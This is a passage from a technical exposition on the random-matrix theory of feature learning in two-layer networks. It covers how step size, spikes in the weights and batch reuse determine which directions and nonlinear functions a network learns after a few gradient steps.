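The step size η determines how large the update is relative to the initial weights, which have an operator norm of order 1 and a Frobenius norm of √N. Because the update is rank-one, its operator and Frobenius norms are equal, and both are proportional to η. A constant η therefore makes the update comparable to the initial weights in operator norm, and η of order √N makes it comparable in Frobenius norm. If η shrinks towards zero as the network grows, the test error after refitting doesn't change. If η grows faster than √N, the update becomes much larger than the initial weights and the inputs to the activation grow without bound. Ba and colleagues study constant η and η of order √N.

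In both cases they freeze W₁ after the step and fit the output weights by ridge regression on a fresh set of n examples.

They prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds for constant η if the activation is odd. The equivalence relies on the neurons being nearly perpendicular, and the gradient step barely changes the angles between them. In the worked example with d = 1,000 and η = 5, the shared shift adds about 0.0015 to the cosine between two typical neurons, whereas random weight vectors already have cosines of about 0.03. The bound for fixed kernels therefore still applies to the trained features, and for the centred ReLU target the test error can't fall below 0.091. The network has learned a feature in the sense that its weights overlap with β, but it still does no better than the best linear function of the inputs.

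Ba and colleagues prove that the step lowers the test error below that of the untrained features by a positive amount for every n/d, N/d and ridge penalty strength, unless η, μ₁ or b is zero. The error falls because a spike along β lets the output layer produce the same linear function with smaller weights. Smaller weights amplify the noise in the Gaussian equivalent features less and incur a smaller ridge penalty.

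This result has no threshold. At η = 3 in the worked case, the weights have no outlier and their top singular vector has no overlap with β, yet the error after refitting is lower than before the step. Refitting uses labels, so it can exploit a spike that can't be detected from the singular vectors of W₁ alone.

The improvement from the step depends on the two ratios. With unlimited data, the improvement increases with η. As the network becomes very wide, the improvement goes to zero. Ba and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that wide random features already have a lower error, which leaves less to gain. The spike also becomes weaker relative to the initial weights, whose singular values grow with N/d. In the worked case with η = 5, making the network five times wider removes the outlier.

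Gaussian equivalence survives any fixed number of such steps, but the proof doesn't cover a number of steps that grows with n. In a longer run by Ba and colleagues, the Gaussian model began to overestimate the error after about 30 steps, when the network also started to learn the nonlinear part of the target.

The weight spike should reappear in the hidden features. Ba and colleagues conjectured that the conjugate kernel on new data also has an outlier, at the position the Gaussian model predicts, with an eigenvector that correlates with the labels. Their simulations supported this, and Wang and colleagues later proved a result of this kind.

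### Step sizes that grow as √N

Now let η = C√N for a constant C. The output weight aᵢ is a standard Gaussian number zᵢ divided by √N, so the factors of √N cancel. If n/d is large, g is close to μ₁bβ and neuron i receives

w·x ≈ (initial wᵢ·x) + κᵢ · (β·x), with κᵢ = C μ₁ b zᵢ

The first term is a random number of order 1 that depends little on the target. The second is now also of order 1, so each neuron responds noticeably to β·x. The neurons' weight vectors also share a direction strongly enough that they are no longer nearly perpendicular, and Gaussian equivalence fails.

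Ba and colleagues use this to construct a good second layer by hand. Because the zᵢ vary, some neurons have κᵢ close to any value κ one might want. Select those neurons and average their outputs. The initial terms differ from neuron to neuron and average out, which leaves a smoothed version of the activation,

h(β·x) = average of σ(κ · (β·x) + G) over a standard Gaussian G

This is a nonlinear function of exactly the right projection. Let τ be the smallest average squared difference between the target and h that any κ can achieve. For bounded activations and n/d above some constant, Ba and colleagues prove that ridge regression with a suitably small penalty has a test error of at most

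10τ + C′ · (√(τ·d/n) + d/n)

for some constant C′. The number τ is a simple integral, which one can compute for any pair of activation and target.

For the error function, erf, smoothing only rescales the argument, giving h(z) = erf(κz/√3). If the target is also erf, then κ = √3 reproduces it exactly, τ is 0, and the test error after one large step is of order d/n. The nonlinear part of erf, which sets the lower bound on the error of fixed kernels, has variance 0.040, about 9% of the total. When both functions are tanh, τ isn't zero, but Ba and colleagues prove that the error still falls below the fixed-kernel bound for large enough n/d.

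The constant C matters more in practice than the theorem suggests. When the activation and target function are both erf, μ₁b is 0.42. With η = √N, a neuron reaches κ = √3 only if its output weight is 4.1 standard deviations from zero, and a network of 2,000 neurons will usually contain none. With η = 4√N, about one standard deviation is enough. However, ridge regression can combine neurons with different κᵢ, so it doesn't need a neuron with κ exactly equal to √3.

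This advantage over kernels exists only for certain pairs of activation and target. When both were SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU, τ was about 0.03, and in simulations at d = 1,024 the test error levelled off above zero even for large steps. The worked case fails more clearly, because a tanh network with no bias terms can represent only odd functions, and the nonlinear part of the centred ReLU target is entirely even. The error therefore stays at or above 0.091 for any step size, even though the overlap with β can be as good as the data allow.

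The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, because the exact error is much harder to calculate without Gaussian equivalence. Cui, Pesce and colleagues later calculated it in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) by treating the trained network as a spiked random features model. Other work covers step sizes between the two scalings.

### What the simplifications leave out

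Because the output layer is frozen during the step, the neuron-side direction of the spike is the random vector a, so how strongly a neuron takes part is unrelated to how useful it is. When both layers train together, the output weights also change, and the next gradient depends on those changes. The small initial output is another simplification. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) show in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* that under the lazy scaling, where the initial output is as large as the labels, the spike follows the residual y − f(x) instead of y, so part of it points towards cancelling the network's random initial output.

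The fresh data for the second fit keep W₁ independent of the inputs on which one evaluates the features. Ba and colleagues compare this to pretraining on one dataset and fitting a final layer on another. Most networks train both layers on the same examples, and the difference isn't a technicality. The sum Xᵀy contains the term yⱼxⱼ, whose inner product with xⱼ is about d·yⱼ. After division by n, the projection of a training input onto Xᵀy/n is

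b · (β·xⱼ) + (d/n) · yⱼ + noise from the other examples

With n/d = 4, the feature's value on each training example includes a quarter of that example's label, so a second fit on the same examples would overestimate how predictive the feature is on new inputs.

The leak can help in a second gradient step. Moniri and Hassani analyse two steps with sizes of order N^α₁ and N^α₂, both exponents below ½. The second step can add several outliers. Their number is α₂/(½ − α₁) rounded down, which is 2 for α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45. If the second step uses fresh examples, the network still learns only directions in which the target has a linear part. If the second step reuses the first batch, the network can also learn directions with a higher information exponent, for suitable α₁ and α₂. The leak makes this plausible because the slopes σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) now depend on yⱼ, so the second gradient contains nonlinear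 functions of the labels.

The assumption of isotropic Gaussian inputs is probably the most restrictive for anyone who wants to apply the result to real data. Sonthalia and colleagues replace it with inputs that have a power-law covariance and one added spike, with fewer examples than dimensions. The gradient then has two main rank-one parts. One comes from the labels, as before, and the other points along the data's own spike. For smooth activations, and under conditions on the weights and the power law, the variance of the data spike decides which parts are visible:

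- If it grows more slowly than √n, the gradient is still close to rank one.
- Between √n and n, it is close to rank two.
- At order n and above, the direction of the data spike dominates.

ReLU strengthens the data part further. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so if one input direction dominates, the sign of the input along that direction largely determines which neurons are active. The slope fluctuations, which averaged out in the isotropic case, then form a strong rank-one pattern. In simulations with 750 examples, 1,000 dimensions and 1,250 neurons, the label part of the gradient was much weaker relative to the rest for ReLU than for the smooth activations ELU, Swish and SoftPlus.

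An outlier singular value after the first step on real data may reflect the strongest direction of the inputs rather than the task. Comparing its singular vector with the top principal component of the inputs helps distinguish the two cases, as does repeating the step with shuffled labels.

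## Choosing the step size and calculating the test error

Gaussian equivalence fails in stages between a constant step size and one that grows as √N. Throughout this range, one gradient step adds nearly the same rank-one pattern to the weights. The nonlinear activation then produces powers of the learned projection in the hidden features, and more of these powers stand out when the step is larger. Moniri and colleagues derive how many stand out and use that number to calculate the test error.

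### From one spike in the weights to several in the features

Let v be the unit vector along Xᵀy, the direction that the step adds to the weights, and let t = v·x be the projection of a new input onto it. After the step, neuron i receives

wᵢ·x + s·aᵢ·t

where wᵢ is its initial weight vector and s = ημ₁√(b² + Q·d/n) is the strength of the weight spike. Write u for the first term and δ for the second. Hermite polynomials have a simple addition rule, for example H₂(u + δ) = H₂(u) + 2δH₁(u) + δ². Applying it to every term in the expansion of the activation gives

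σ(u + δ) = σ(u) + c₁δ + c₂δ² + c₃δ³ + … + mixed terms

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the activation's Hermite coefficients, so c₁ = μ₁. A mixed term is a power of δ times a Hermite polynomial in u, such as 2c₂δH₁(u).

If η grows as n^α, a typical δ is of order n^(α−1/2), because aᵢ is about 1/√N. The mixed terms multiply this small number by values that look random across neurons and examples. They form a matrix that is smaller than the bulk by about the same factor, so one can drop them as long as α is below 1/2. The pure powers have equally small entries, but the matrix with entries c_kδ^k has rank one, and its entries add up along a single direction. Measured against √n, the scale of the untrained features' singular values, its strength for Gaussian output weights is

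1·3·5·…·(2k−1) · |c_k| · s^k / N^((k−1)/2)

In the proportional limit only the power of n matters. It is n^(kα − (k−1)/2), so the k-th term outgrows the bulk when α exceeds (k−1)/(2k). This gives the rule of Moniri and colleagues: the step adds ℓ outliers to the feature matrix when

(ℓ−1)/(2ℓ) < α < ℓ/(2ℓ+2)

| Outliers ℓ | Range of α | Range of n^α at n = 1,000 | Powers of t in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
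| 1 | 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | t |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | t, t² |
| 3 | 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13.3 | t, t², t³ |

A power of t is missing if its coefficient is zero. A tanh layer has no t² term because c₂ = 0, and a ReLU layer has no t³ term.

Moniri and colleagues simulated a network with a ReLU activation, shifted to have mean zero, using n = 1,000, N = 500 and d = 300. The target was H₁ + H₂ plus noise, and the step size was n^0.29, or about 7.4, which falls in the second row. The histogram of singular values had two outliers. Their left singular vectors have one entry per example, and one vector aligned with the values of t and the other with the values of t². More generally, they prove that the top ℓ left singular vectors span the same space as t, t², …, t^ℓ in the limit.

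Convergence to the limit is slow, though. At α = 0.29, the second term grows relative to the bulk only as n^0.08, which is 1.7 for a thousand examples and 3 for a million.

### The error with a finite number of outliers

Moniri and colleagues prove that one can replace the trained features with the untrained ones plus the first ℓ rank-one terms without changing the limiting training or test error. Gaussian equivalence still holds for the untrained part. The problem then becomes ridge regression on noisy linear features plus a few strong nonlinear ones, which random matrix theory can handle. The proof assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs, a single-index target, a positive ridge penalty and a fresh batch for the second fit. Unlike some earlier proofs, it doesn't need an odd activation.

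The resulting formulas are long, but those for the training loss are readable when written in terms of q = b²/(b² + Q·d/n), the overlap between v and the target direction.

- With ℓ = 1, the step removes a fraction q of the loss that the target's linear part caused before the step.
- With ℓ = 2, it also removes a fraction (2/3)q² of the loss that the quadratic part caused.

The factor 2/3 arises because the new feature is t², whereas the target contains H₂ = t² − 1. The mean square of t² is 3, of which H₂ contributes 2 and the constant contributes 1. A model without an intercept can't subtract the constant, so including an intercept in the second fit should help.

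The test error behaves similarly. With ℓ = 1, it falls by q·b² times a factor that doesn't depend on the target. With ℓ = 2, it falls further by the product of q², the square of the target's quadratic coefficient, and another factor that doesn't depend on the target. If b = 0, then q = 0 and nothing improves at any ℓ.

With one outlier, the network can't learn any nonlinear part of the target. Its test error falls below the bound for fixed kernels when there are two outliers. For the centred ReLU target, that bound is 0.091, of which the quadratic part accounts for 0.080. If n/d = 4 in the gradient step, q is 0.75, and the features can explain at most q² = 0.56 of the quadratic part. This lowers the bound to 0.047, assuming an intercept and an activation with c₂ ≠ 0. A larger second batch can't lower it further, because the error in v comes from the first batch.

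To isolate the quadratic gain, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets, H₁ plus noise of variance 1 and H₁ plus a quadratic part of variance 1. Both have the same b and Q, and therefore the same q, which is 0.63 in their simulation. The errors for the two targets fell together up to α = 1/4. They separated between 1/4 and 1/3 because only the second target had a quadratic part to learn. The theory predicts that the errors stay constant within each range of α and jump at the boundaries.

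Their analysis leaves two cases open. At a boundary such as α = 1/4, the next term is as large as the bulk, so whether it produces an outlier depends on the constants. At α = 1/2, the number of outliers diverges and the mixed terms are no longer small.

### The spiked random features model

Cui and colleagues treat this largest step size, η = C√N. They replace the trained network with a spiked random features model, whose first-layer weights are a random matrix plus one spike. In the simplest version all output weights start at 1/√N, so every neuron receives the same shift:

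wᵢ·x + r·t, with r = s/√N = Cμ₁√(b² + Q·d/n)

Three numbers describe the model: the spike's strength r, its alignment with the target (the cosine √q), and the variance of the random part. Noise in the gradient raises this variance slightly above 1. For a tanh network with a centred ReLU target and n/d = 4, a step with C = 4 raises the variance to about 1.1.

Gaussian equivalence fails in this model because σ(wᵢ·x + rt) depends strongly and nonlinearly on t. But suppose we look only at inputs with one particular value of t. For these inputs, the shift is a constant, and σ(u + rt) is just another activation applied to a random projection. The usual replacement works again, with coefficients that depend on t:

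μ₀(t)·1 + μ₁(t)·Wx + μ₂(t)·z

If we ignore the small change in variance, then

μ₀(t) = average of σ(G + rt)

μ₁(t) = average of G·σ(G + rt)

μ₂(t)² = average of σ(G + rt)² − μ₀(t)² − μ₁(t)²

where G is a standard Gaussian variable. W is the random part of the weights, and z is again independent noise. The features are now nonlinear in t and linear in every other direction of the input. At r = 0 the coefficients are constants and the model is the ordinary random features model.

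To get the test error, write the target's projection as β·x = √q·t + √(1−q)·h, where h is a standard Gaussian variable independent of t. The fitted network then predicts

m·μ₀(t) + ζ·t·μ₁(t) + ψ·h·μ₁(t) + remainder

The number m measures how much the output layer uses the nonlinear function of t, while ζ and ψ measure how much it uses the random part of the weights to extract t and h. Two more numbers give the variance of the remainder, which comes from irrelevant input directions and the noise z. All five depend on one another through averages over t and the singular values of W. One can solve for them by starting from a guess and applying the equations until the values stop changing. The test error is then found by substituting these values into the formula for the average squared difference between the network's output and g(β·x).

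Cui and colleagues derived these self-consistent equations with the replica method, which is not rigorous. The equations describe the simplified model, but their predictions agree well with trained networks at d = 2,000. In networks with d = N = 2,000, a larger r gave a lower test error, and r = 0.2 was already much better than r = 0. For a sign target, better alignment also lowered the error at every sample size. More data in the gradient step improves the alignment, so a larger first batch lowers the learning curves of the second fit, even though r becomes smaller.

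Even with perfect alignment, one step usually leaves some error. With equal initial output weights, the network can use only two functions of t, μ₀(t) and t·μ₁(t). With the best ridge penalty, the error is at least the distance from the target to the nearest linear combination of these functions, and at most the distance from the target to the nearest multiple of μ₀. For example, if the activation is erf, the target is sin(β·x) and r = 1, the two functions are proportional to erf(t/√3) and t·e^(−t²/3).

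| Available functions | Smallest average squared error | Share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|
| linear function (fixed kernels) | 0.064 | 15% |
| μ₀(t) only | 0.022 | 5% |
| μ₀(t) and t·μ₁(t) | 0.003 | 0.7% |

More variety in the initial output weights helps because neurons with different aᵢ receive different shifts. k distinct values generally give 2k functions to combine.

### The deterministic equivalent

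*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* gives a proof for the largest step size. Its main tool is a deterministic equivalent, a nonrandom matrix that can replace the resolvent (FᵀF/N − zI)⁻¹ of the features in traces and in projections onto a few directions. The resolvent determines the spectrum, and at z = −λ it also appears in the ridge solution, so one result covers both the spectrum and the test error.

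The proof treats the projection t separately, because the features depend on it far more than on any other direction. It averages over the remaining randomness in the data and then over the initial weights. The result depends on only two numbers per neuron: its share of the spike and the component of its initial weight vector along the target direction.

The rigorous result requires the first batch to contain at least d^(1+ε) examples for some ε > 0, slightly more than the proportional limit allows. The gradient direction then converges to β. If the first batch is only proportional to d, the random part of the new weights has more variance in some directions than in others, which the model of Cui and colleagues leaves out. Their formulas are an approximation in that case, although simulations suggest it is a good one.

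The proof also shows that for α < 1/2, the bulk of the feature spectrum keeps its untrained shape and training adds outliers to it. At the largest step size, the bulk changes too. In an example with a ReLU network and a sine target, it becomes wider, with a longer upper tail. The paper explains informally that more outliers appear as α approaches 1/2 and some of them merge with the bulk. The conditional description suggests another explanation. Each example has its own μ₁(t) and μ₂(t), so different rows of the feature matrix have different scales, and unequal variances widen a bulk. Both coefficients are bounded for the activations in the theorem, so the longer tail should still end at a finite edge rather than follow a power law.

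Some outlier eigenvalues lie beyond the bulk and grow in proportion to d. They come from μ₀(t), the average output of neurons that share the same shift, and there is one for each distinct output weight. The paper calls them spurious because their number depends on the initialisation of the output layer.

The functions available to the network also depend on how the output weights are initialised. With an erf activation and equal output weights, μ₀ either only increases or only decreases. If the weights take two distinct values, μ₀ can change direction twice. In simulations with N = 2,048, a ReLU activation and a tanh target, the test error dropped markedly when the output weights took two or four values instead of one.

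### Data that no line separates

The expansion works the same way if the strong directions are in the data. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the XOR problem. The inputs form four equal Gaussian clusters with means p₁, −p₁, p₂ and −p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are perpendicular and equally long. The first two clusters are labeled +1 and the other two −1. Every linear function of the input has the same average in both classes, so no line separates them, but the quadratic function (p₁·x)² − (p₂·x)² does.

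If the cluster means have a fixed length, Gaussian equivalence describes the bulk of an untrained network's conjugate kernel. The kernel can have up to four outliers. Two reflect the cluster means, and the activation's quadratic part can produce the other two even for pure noise. In the limit, none of the outliers' eigenvectors overlaps with the labels.

Cranston and colleagues replace the linear equivalent with a quadratic one:

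features ≈ features of the noise alone + linear term + quadratic term

Both added terms have low rank. The linear term grows with the length of the cluster means and the quadratic term with its square divided by √n. If the signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of a cluster mean divided by the noise variance in one direction, the quadratic term matches the bulk when this ratio is of order √n. There are two other ways to make it matter:

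| Signal-to-noise ratio | Examples | First-layer weights | Can an outlier align with the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | order d | random | no |
| order √n | order d | random | yes |
| constant | order d | random plus a spike of order N^(1/4) | yes |
| constant | order d² | random | yes |

Each "yes" requires c₂ ≠ 0 and a signal above a BBP threshold. A tanh network therefore fails in all four cases.

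In simulations with 5,000 examples, d = N = 15,000 and a ReLU activation, a signal-to-noise ratio of 36 produced two outliers whose eigenvectors separated the four clusters but not the two classes. At a ratio of 1,225, the top two eigenvalues rose to about 154, but their eigenvectors were still useless for classification. Only the fourth eigenvector matched the labels, and keeping only the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would have discarded it.

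In the third row of the table, the weight spike shifts each neuron's input by the same order as a gradient step with α = 1/4, the boundary that Moniri and colleagues left open. For a spike along p₂ and a signal-to-noise ratio of 36, the learned projection is near 0 for one class and near +6 or −6 for the other, so its square separates the classes. Because the quadratic term is now comparable to the bulk, there is a BBP transition, which depends on the constants.

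Cranston and colleagues also took first-layer weights from a 20-layer network after 50 training steps on two classes of CIFAR-10 images and used them to compute the kernel on XOR data. The kernel's fourth eigenvector matched the XOR labels, although the network had not been trained on those labels. This supports the idea that weight spikes make quadratic features available, but it isn't evidence that the network had learned the XOR task. One of the cluster axes is the all-ones direction, which corresponds to overall brightness in an image, and weights trained on photographs may well have a strong component along it.

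### When a spike changes the error at all

A single spike doesn't change the limiting histogram of eigenvalues, so it isn't obvious whether it affects the test error. In *Generalization for Least Squares Regression with Simple Spiked Covariances*, Li and Sonthalia (2024) examine this for linear regression, where each input is the sum of a spike part and a bulk part. If the target depends on both parts through the same coefficients, the spike changes the error only by a correction that vanishes in the limit. If the target depends on the spike part alone, the limiting error contains a term proportional to (β·μ)², where μ is the spike direction.

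A trained network's nonlinear features resemble the second case. They contain t² only because of the spike, and the bulk just adds noise. The analogy is imperfect because Li and Sonthalia assume that the spike and bulk are independent, whereas in a network both depend on the same inputs.

A correction that vanishes in the limit can still be large in an experiment. In one example, with d = 5,000, label noise of variance 25 and only 100 training examples, the limiting formula gives an error of 0.51. The correction adds 0.25, and simulations agree with the corrected value.

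A visible spike can even raise the error. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, consider regression without a ridge penalty, where the fit is the shortest coefficient vector that reproduces the training labels. Let γ = d/n and let θ be the spike's excess variance. With more examples than dimensions, and a target linear in the whole input, the spike drops out of the error completely. With more dimensions than examples, aligning the target with the spike lowers the error only if

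θ > γ(γ − 2)

This threshold differs from the BBP threshold of √γ. (Li and Sonthalia place the transition at (1 + √γ)², where the spike's norm equals that of the noise, but an outlier appears at smaller spikes.) For γ = 4, spikes between 2 and 8 produce an outlier but do not help. At θ = 4, with noiseless labels and |β| = 1, the error is 0.94 for an aligned target and 0.75 for a perpendicular one. At θ = 20, the aligned error falls to 0.44.

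These are absolute errors, and the aligned labels vary more. At θ = 4 their variance is 5 instead of 1, so the error is 19% of the label variance for the aligned target and 75% for the perpendicular one. Much of the apparent harm therefore comes from the larger label variance, and one should divide the error by that variance before concluding that an aligned spike has hurt a model.

Li and Sonthalia find similar reversals in three-layer ReLU networks, where the effect of alignment depends on how strongly the target relies on the spike. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) addresses the same question for a gradient step on spiked data and identifies settings in which the step lowers the error.

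### Which equivalent model to use

The table lists which model is valid at each step size and how to tell from a simulation that the step is too large for that model.

| Step size η | Model of the trained features | What it can learn | Sign that it no longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | linear map plus noise | linear part | error falls below the fixed-kernel bound |
| n^α, α < 1/2 | untrained features plus ℓ rank-one terms | linear part, and powers of t up to ℓ | extra outliers, or a wider bulk |
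| C√N | linear map plus noise for each value of t | a limited set of nonlinear functions of t | inputs to the activation grow with N |

The exponents are for a gradient multiplied by √N, as in the work of Ba and colleagues and Moniri and colleagues. Cui and colleagues omit this factor, which adds 1/2 to every exponent, so their step of order d corresponds to the √N step in the table.

The step size in a single training run does not determine a scaling exponent. With n = 1,000, a step of 7.4 can be written as n^0.29, as a constant 7.4, or as 0.23√n. For a given network, it is better to compute the strength of each rank-one term from the formula above. In a ReLU network with d = 1,000, n = 4,000, N = 2,000 and a centred ReLU target, the quadratic term reaches strength 1, roughly the scale of the bulk, only at η ≈ 30. The exponent rule alone would suggest n^(1/4) ≈ 8. Since 30 isn't far below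 √N ≈ 45, the regime in the middle row of the table covers only a narrow range of step sizes for this network.

In this example, η = 30 corresponds to r ≈ 0.19, about the value at which Cui and colleagues already saw a clear gain. When r is small, μ₀(t) is close to c₁rt + c₂r²t² + …, so the spiked random features model approximately includes the polynomial terms. It is therefore the safer choice for moderately large steps, though it requires solving more equations.

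One can test the polynomial model directly by computing the trained features F and the untrained features F₀ on the same fresh inputs, subtracting F₀ and the first ℓ rank-one terms from F, and examining the singular values of the remainder. They should all be small compared with the bulk. One large value suggests a missing term, and adding the next nonzero power of t should remove it. If many values are large, the mixed terms matter and one needs the conditional model.

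A small first batch leaves uneven variance in the weights, which can also make simulations disagree with the spiked random features model. To check for this, one can enlarge only the first batch and recompute the prediction with the new r and q. If the gap between prediction and simulation closes, the small batch caused it. If the gap remains, the next thing to check is the activation, since the simplest version of the model assumes an odd activation with no bias terms. That version also assumes that the initial output weights are all equal, so they are worth checking after the activation.

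## Following the spikes over many training steps

A single gradient step adds one spike to the weights, even if the target depends on several directions. Later steps can add more. The directions they learn and the amount of data they need depend on the target and on whether each step uses new examples.

### Why one step finds one direction

Let b be the vector of the target's linear coefficients, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. With unlimited data, the first step moves neuron i within the space of relevant directions by

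η aᵢ · (μ₁b + 2c₂Hwᵢ + …)

where μ₁ and c₂ are the activation's first two Hermite coefficients. The first term points the same way for every neuron. The second varies from neuron to neuron, so it could separate several directions. But a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to all of them, which leaves Hwᵢ with a length of only about 1/√d. The cubic term is of order 1/d, and so on.

A finite batch adds noise of length about √(d/n) to each neuron's update. If n is of order d, b stands out from this noise but Hwᵢ does not. n has to be of order d² for Hwᵢ to be as long as the noise. By the same argument, a part of degree ℓ needs about d^ℓ examples.

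*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) proves how many examples a single gradient step needs to learn the directions the target depends on. Let d be the input dimension and ℓ the lowest degree in the target's Hermite expansion, apart from the constant. If the batch is smaller than d^ℓ by some power of d, only a vanishing fraction of each neuron's weights lies in the space spanned by those directions after the step. With d^ℓ examples and a step size larger than for ℓ = 1 by a factor of d^((ℓ−1)/2), the fraction is positive, and the neurons together span the directions in the degree-ℓ part. The paper also reports simulations with 40 neurons and targets of the form Hₖ(z₁) + Hₖ(z₂), where Hₖ is the degree-k Hermite polynomial and z₁ and z₂ are the input's projections onto two perpendicular directions. The neurons needed n = d²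 examples to turn towards both directions for k = 2, and n = d³ for k = 3.

If the target has a linear part, b dominates the step however large the batch is. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) avoid this by subtracting the best linear fit from the labels before the step, which makes Hwᵢ the leading term. They prove that a network can then learn a polynomial of degree D in r directions from about d²r + d·r^D examples, if H has rank r. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and D = 4, the network needs about two million examples, ignoring constants, whereas a rotation-invariant kernel needs about 10¹². A second target that depends on the same directions needs only about r^D examples, because one can keep the first layer and refit the output weights.

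### Two targets worked by hand

Consider two targets that differ in one sign:

A: y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂²

B: y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂² − 2

The constant gives B mean zero. With z₊ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₋ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, they become

A: y = √2·z₊ + 2z₊z₋

B: y = √2·z₊ + z₊² + z₋² − 2

Targets A and B both have a linear part along z₊ with squared coefficient 2, and a label variance of 6. The one-step formulas depend on the target only through these two numbers, so the first step produces the same spike for both. For n/d = 4, this spike's overlap with z₊ is at most 2/(2 + 6/4) = 0.57.

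The difference appears in the second step, on a fresh batch. Neuron i now receives roughly G + κz₊, where G is its random initial response and κ is what it gained from the first step. Its next update along the z₋ direction is proportional to the average of

y · σ′(G + κz₊) · z₋

The network's own output doesn't depend on z₋ yet, so it has no effect on this average.

For A, only the term 2z₊z₋ contributes. The average of z₋² is 1, which leaves twice the average of z₊σ′(G + κz₊). Integration by parts turns this into 2κ times the average of σ″(G + κz₊). For a ReLU network with κ = 1, the result is 0.56. Since this no longer shrinks with d, order d examples are enough to find z₋. (With tanh and no bias terms the average is zero, because an odd network has no use for an even term such as z₊z₋.)

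For B, every term in y is even in z₋, so the average is exactly zero. It stays zero in every later step, because the labels don't change when z₋ changes sign.

In A, the second step also separates the neurons. Each neuron's gain along z₊ has the sign of its output weight aᵢ, and its gain along z₋ is proportional to aᵢ² and therefore positive. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards z₁ and those with negative ones towards −z₂, which suits the target (z₁ + z₁²) + (z₂ − z₂²).

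Dandi and colleagues prove the general rule for polynomial targets and activations, with a fixed number of neurons and a fresh batch of order d samples at each step. If the target has a linear part in a new direction when the directions already learned are held at fixed values, the network learns that direction in the next step. Targets that the network can learn completely in this way have the "staircase property". In simulations with a ReLU network at d = 512, the gradient for a target like A changed direction in the second step, while for a target like B it stayed close to the first spike.

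How much a missing direction increases the test error depends on the width. With a fixed number of neurons, the test error is at least the variance that the learned directions leave unexplained. After one step, this is 4/6 of the label variance for A and 2/6 for B. After the second step, A's bound falls to zero while B's stays at 2/6, even though A looked like the harder target after the first.

In a wide network, the features after one large step are nonlinear in the learned direction and linear in all others. The output layer can therefore fit z₊z₋ before the weights align with the z₋ direction. Dandi and colleagues show this by comparing two targets at d = 256. One step lowered the test error well below that of random features for z₁ + z₁z₂, but not for z₁ + z₂z₃, whose nonlinear part doesn't involve the learned direction.

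### The cost of the first direction with fresh data

If the target has no linear part, the staircase cannot start. Gradient descent can still find the first direction from fresh examples, but it needs many more of them. A short calculation shows why the number needed grows as d^(k−1) for information exponents k ≥ 3, but only as d log d for k = 2 and as d for k = 1.

Ben Arous and colleagues analyse the spherical version with one new example per step. The step size is δ/d, and m is the cosine between the weights and the target direction. The loss falls by an amount proportional to m^k, so each step raises m by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1) on average. At this rate, if k ≥ 3, m takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps to grow from 1/√d to a value that doesn't depend on d.

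Each step also changes m at random by about δ/d. After M steps these changes add up to about √M·δ/d, which must not exceed the starting value of 1/√d, so Mδ² ≤ d. Combining the two conditions gives δ ≈ d^(1−k/2) and M ≈ d^(k−1). For k = 3 and d = 1,000, δ is about 0.03 and M is about a million. At k = 2, m grows exponentially, which produces the logarithm. At k = 1, the push towards the target doesn't depend on m.

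Ben Arous and colleagues prove lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) obtains roughly the same dependence on k for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so the search isn't slow because the length of the weight vector is fixed.

*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) reduces the number of fresh examples needed to about d^(k/2) by smoothing the loss, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise near the start. This is plausibly the best one can do with fresh examples. In the gradient of the squared loss, the label appears only in averages of y times some function of x. Methods that use only noisy versions of such averages, called correlational statistical queries, provably need a precision that corresponds to d^(k/2) examples. The step from precision to sample size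 is heuristic, though, because it treats random sampling error as if it were the worst possible error.

### Reusing the same batch

In practice, most training goes through the same examples repeatedly. In the simplest case, which Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, use as an illustration, one neuron starts at zero and takes two steps on the same example (x, y). Keeping only the part of the gradient that contains the label, the first step gives w = ησ′(0)·y·x. The second step adds

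η · y · σ′(c·y) · x, with c = ησ′(0)|x|²

The first step uses the label y. After that step, the weights contain the example itself, so the label enters the slope of the activation. The second step therefore uses y·σ′(cy), a nonlinear function of y, even though the loss is the same.

The same thing happens with a full batch, where the label leak described earlier adds a multiple of yⱼ to the neuron's response to xⱼ. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) calls this "hidden progress" because the weights may still have no overlap with the target direction.

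For the target y = H₃(z), the averages of y·z and y²·z are both zero, but the average of y³·z is 324. Cubing the labels therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. If the activation is smooth and has a cubic Hermite term, as tanh does, expanding y·σ′(G + cy) in powers of y produces a y³ term. The second step then moves the weights towards the target direction. This requires c to be of order 1, so the effect depends on the step size. When η is very small, y·σ′(cy) is only a multiple of y. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes the change between the two regimes as a phase transition induced by the learning rate.

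No function of the labels helps if the target is even. For y = H₄(z), z and −z have the same label, so the average of F(y)·z is zero for every F. Dandi and colleagues prove that reusing a batch of order d for any fixed number of steps doesn't find such a direction. In simulations with one ReLU neuron, d = 5,000 and n = 15,000, reusing one batch gave a clear overlap for H₃ after two steps, while fresh batches gave none. Neither method worked for H₄.

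The next table applies these rules to targets with several directions, with order d examples per step and a fixed number of steps.

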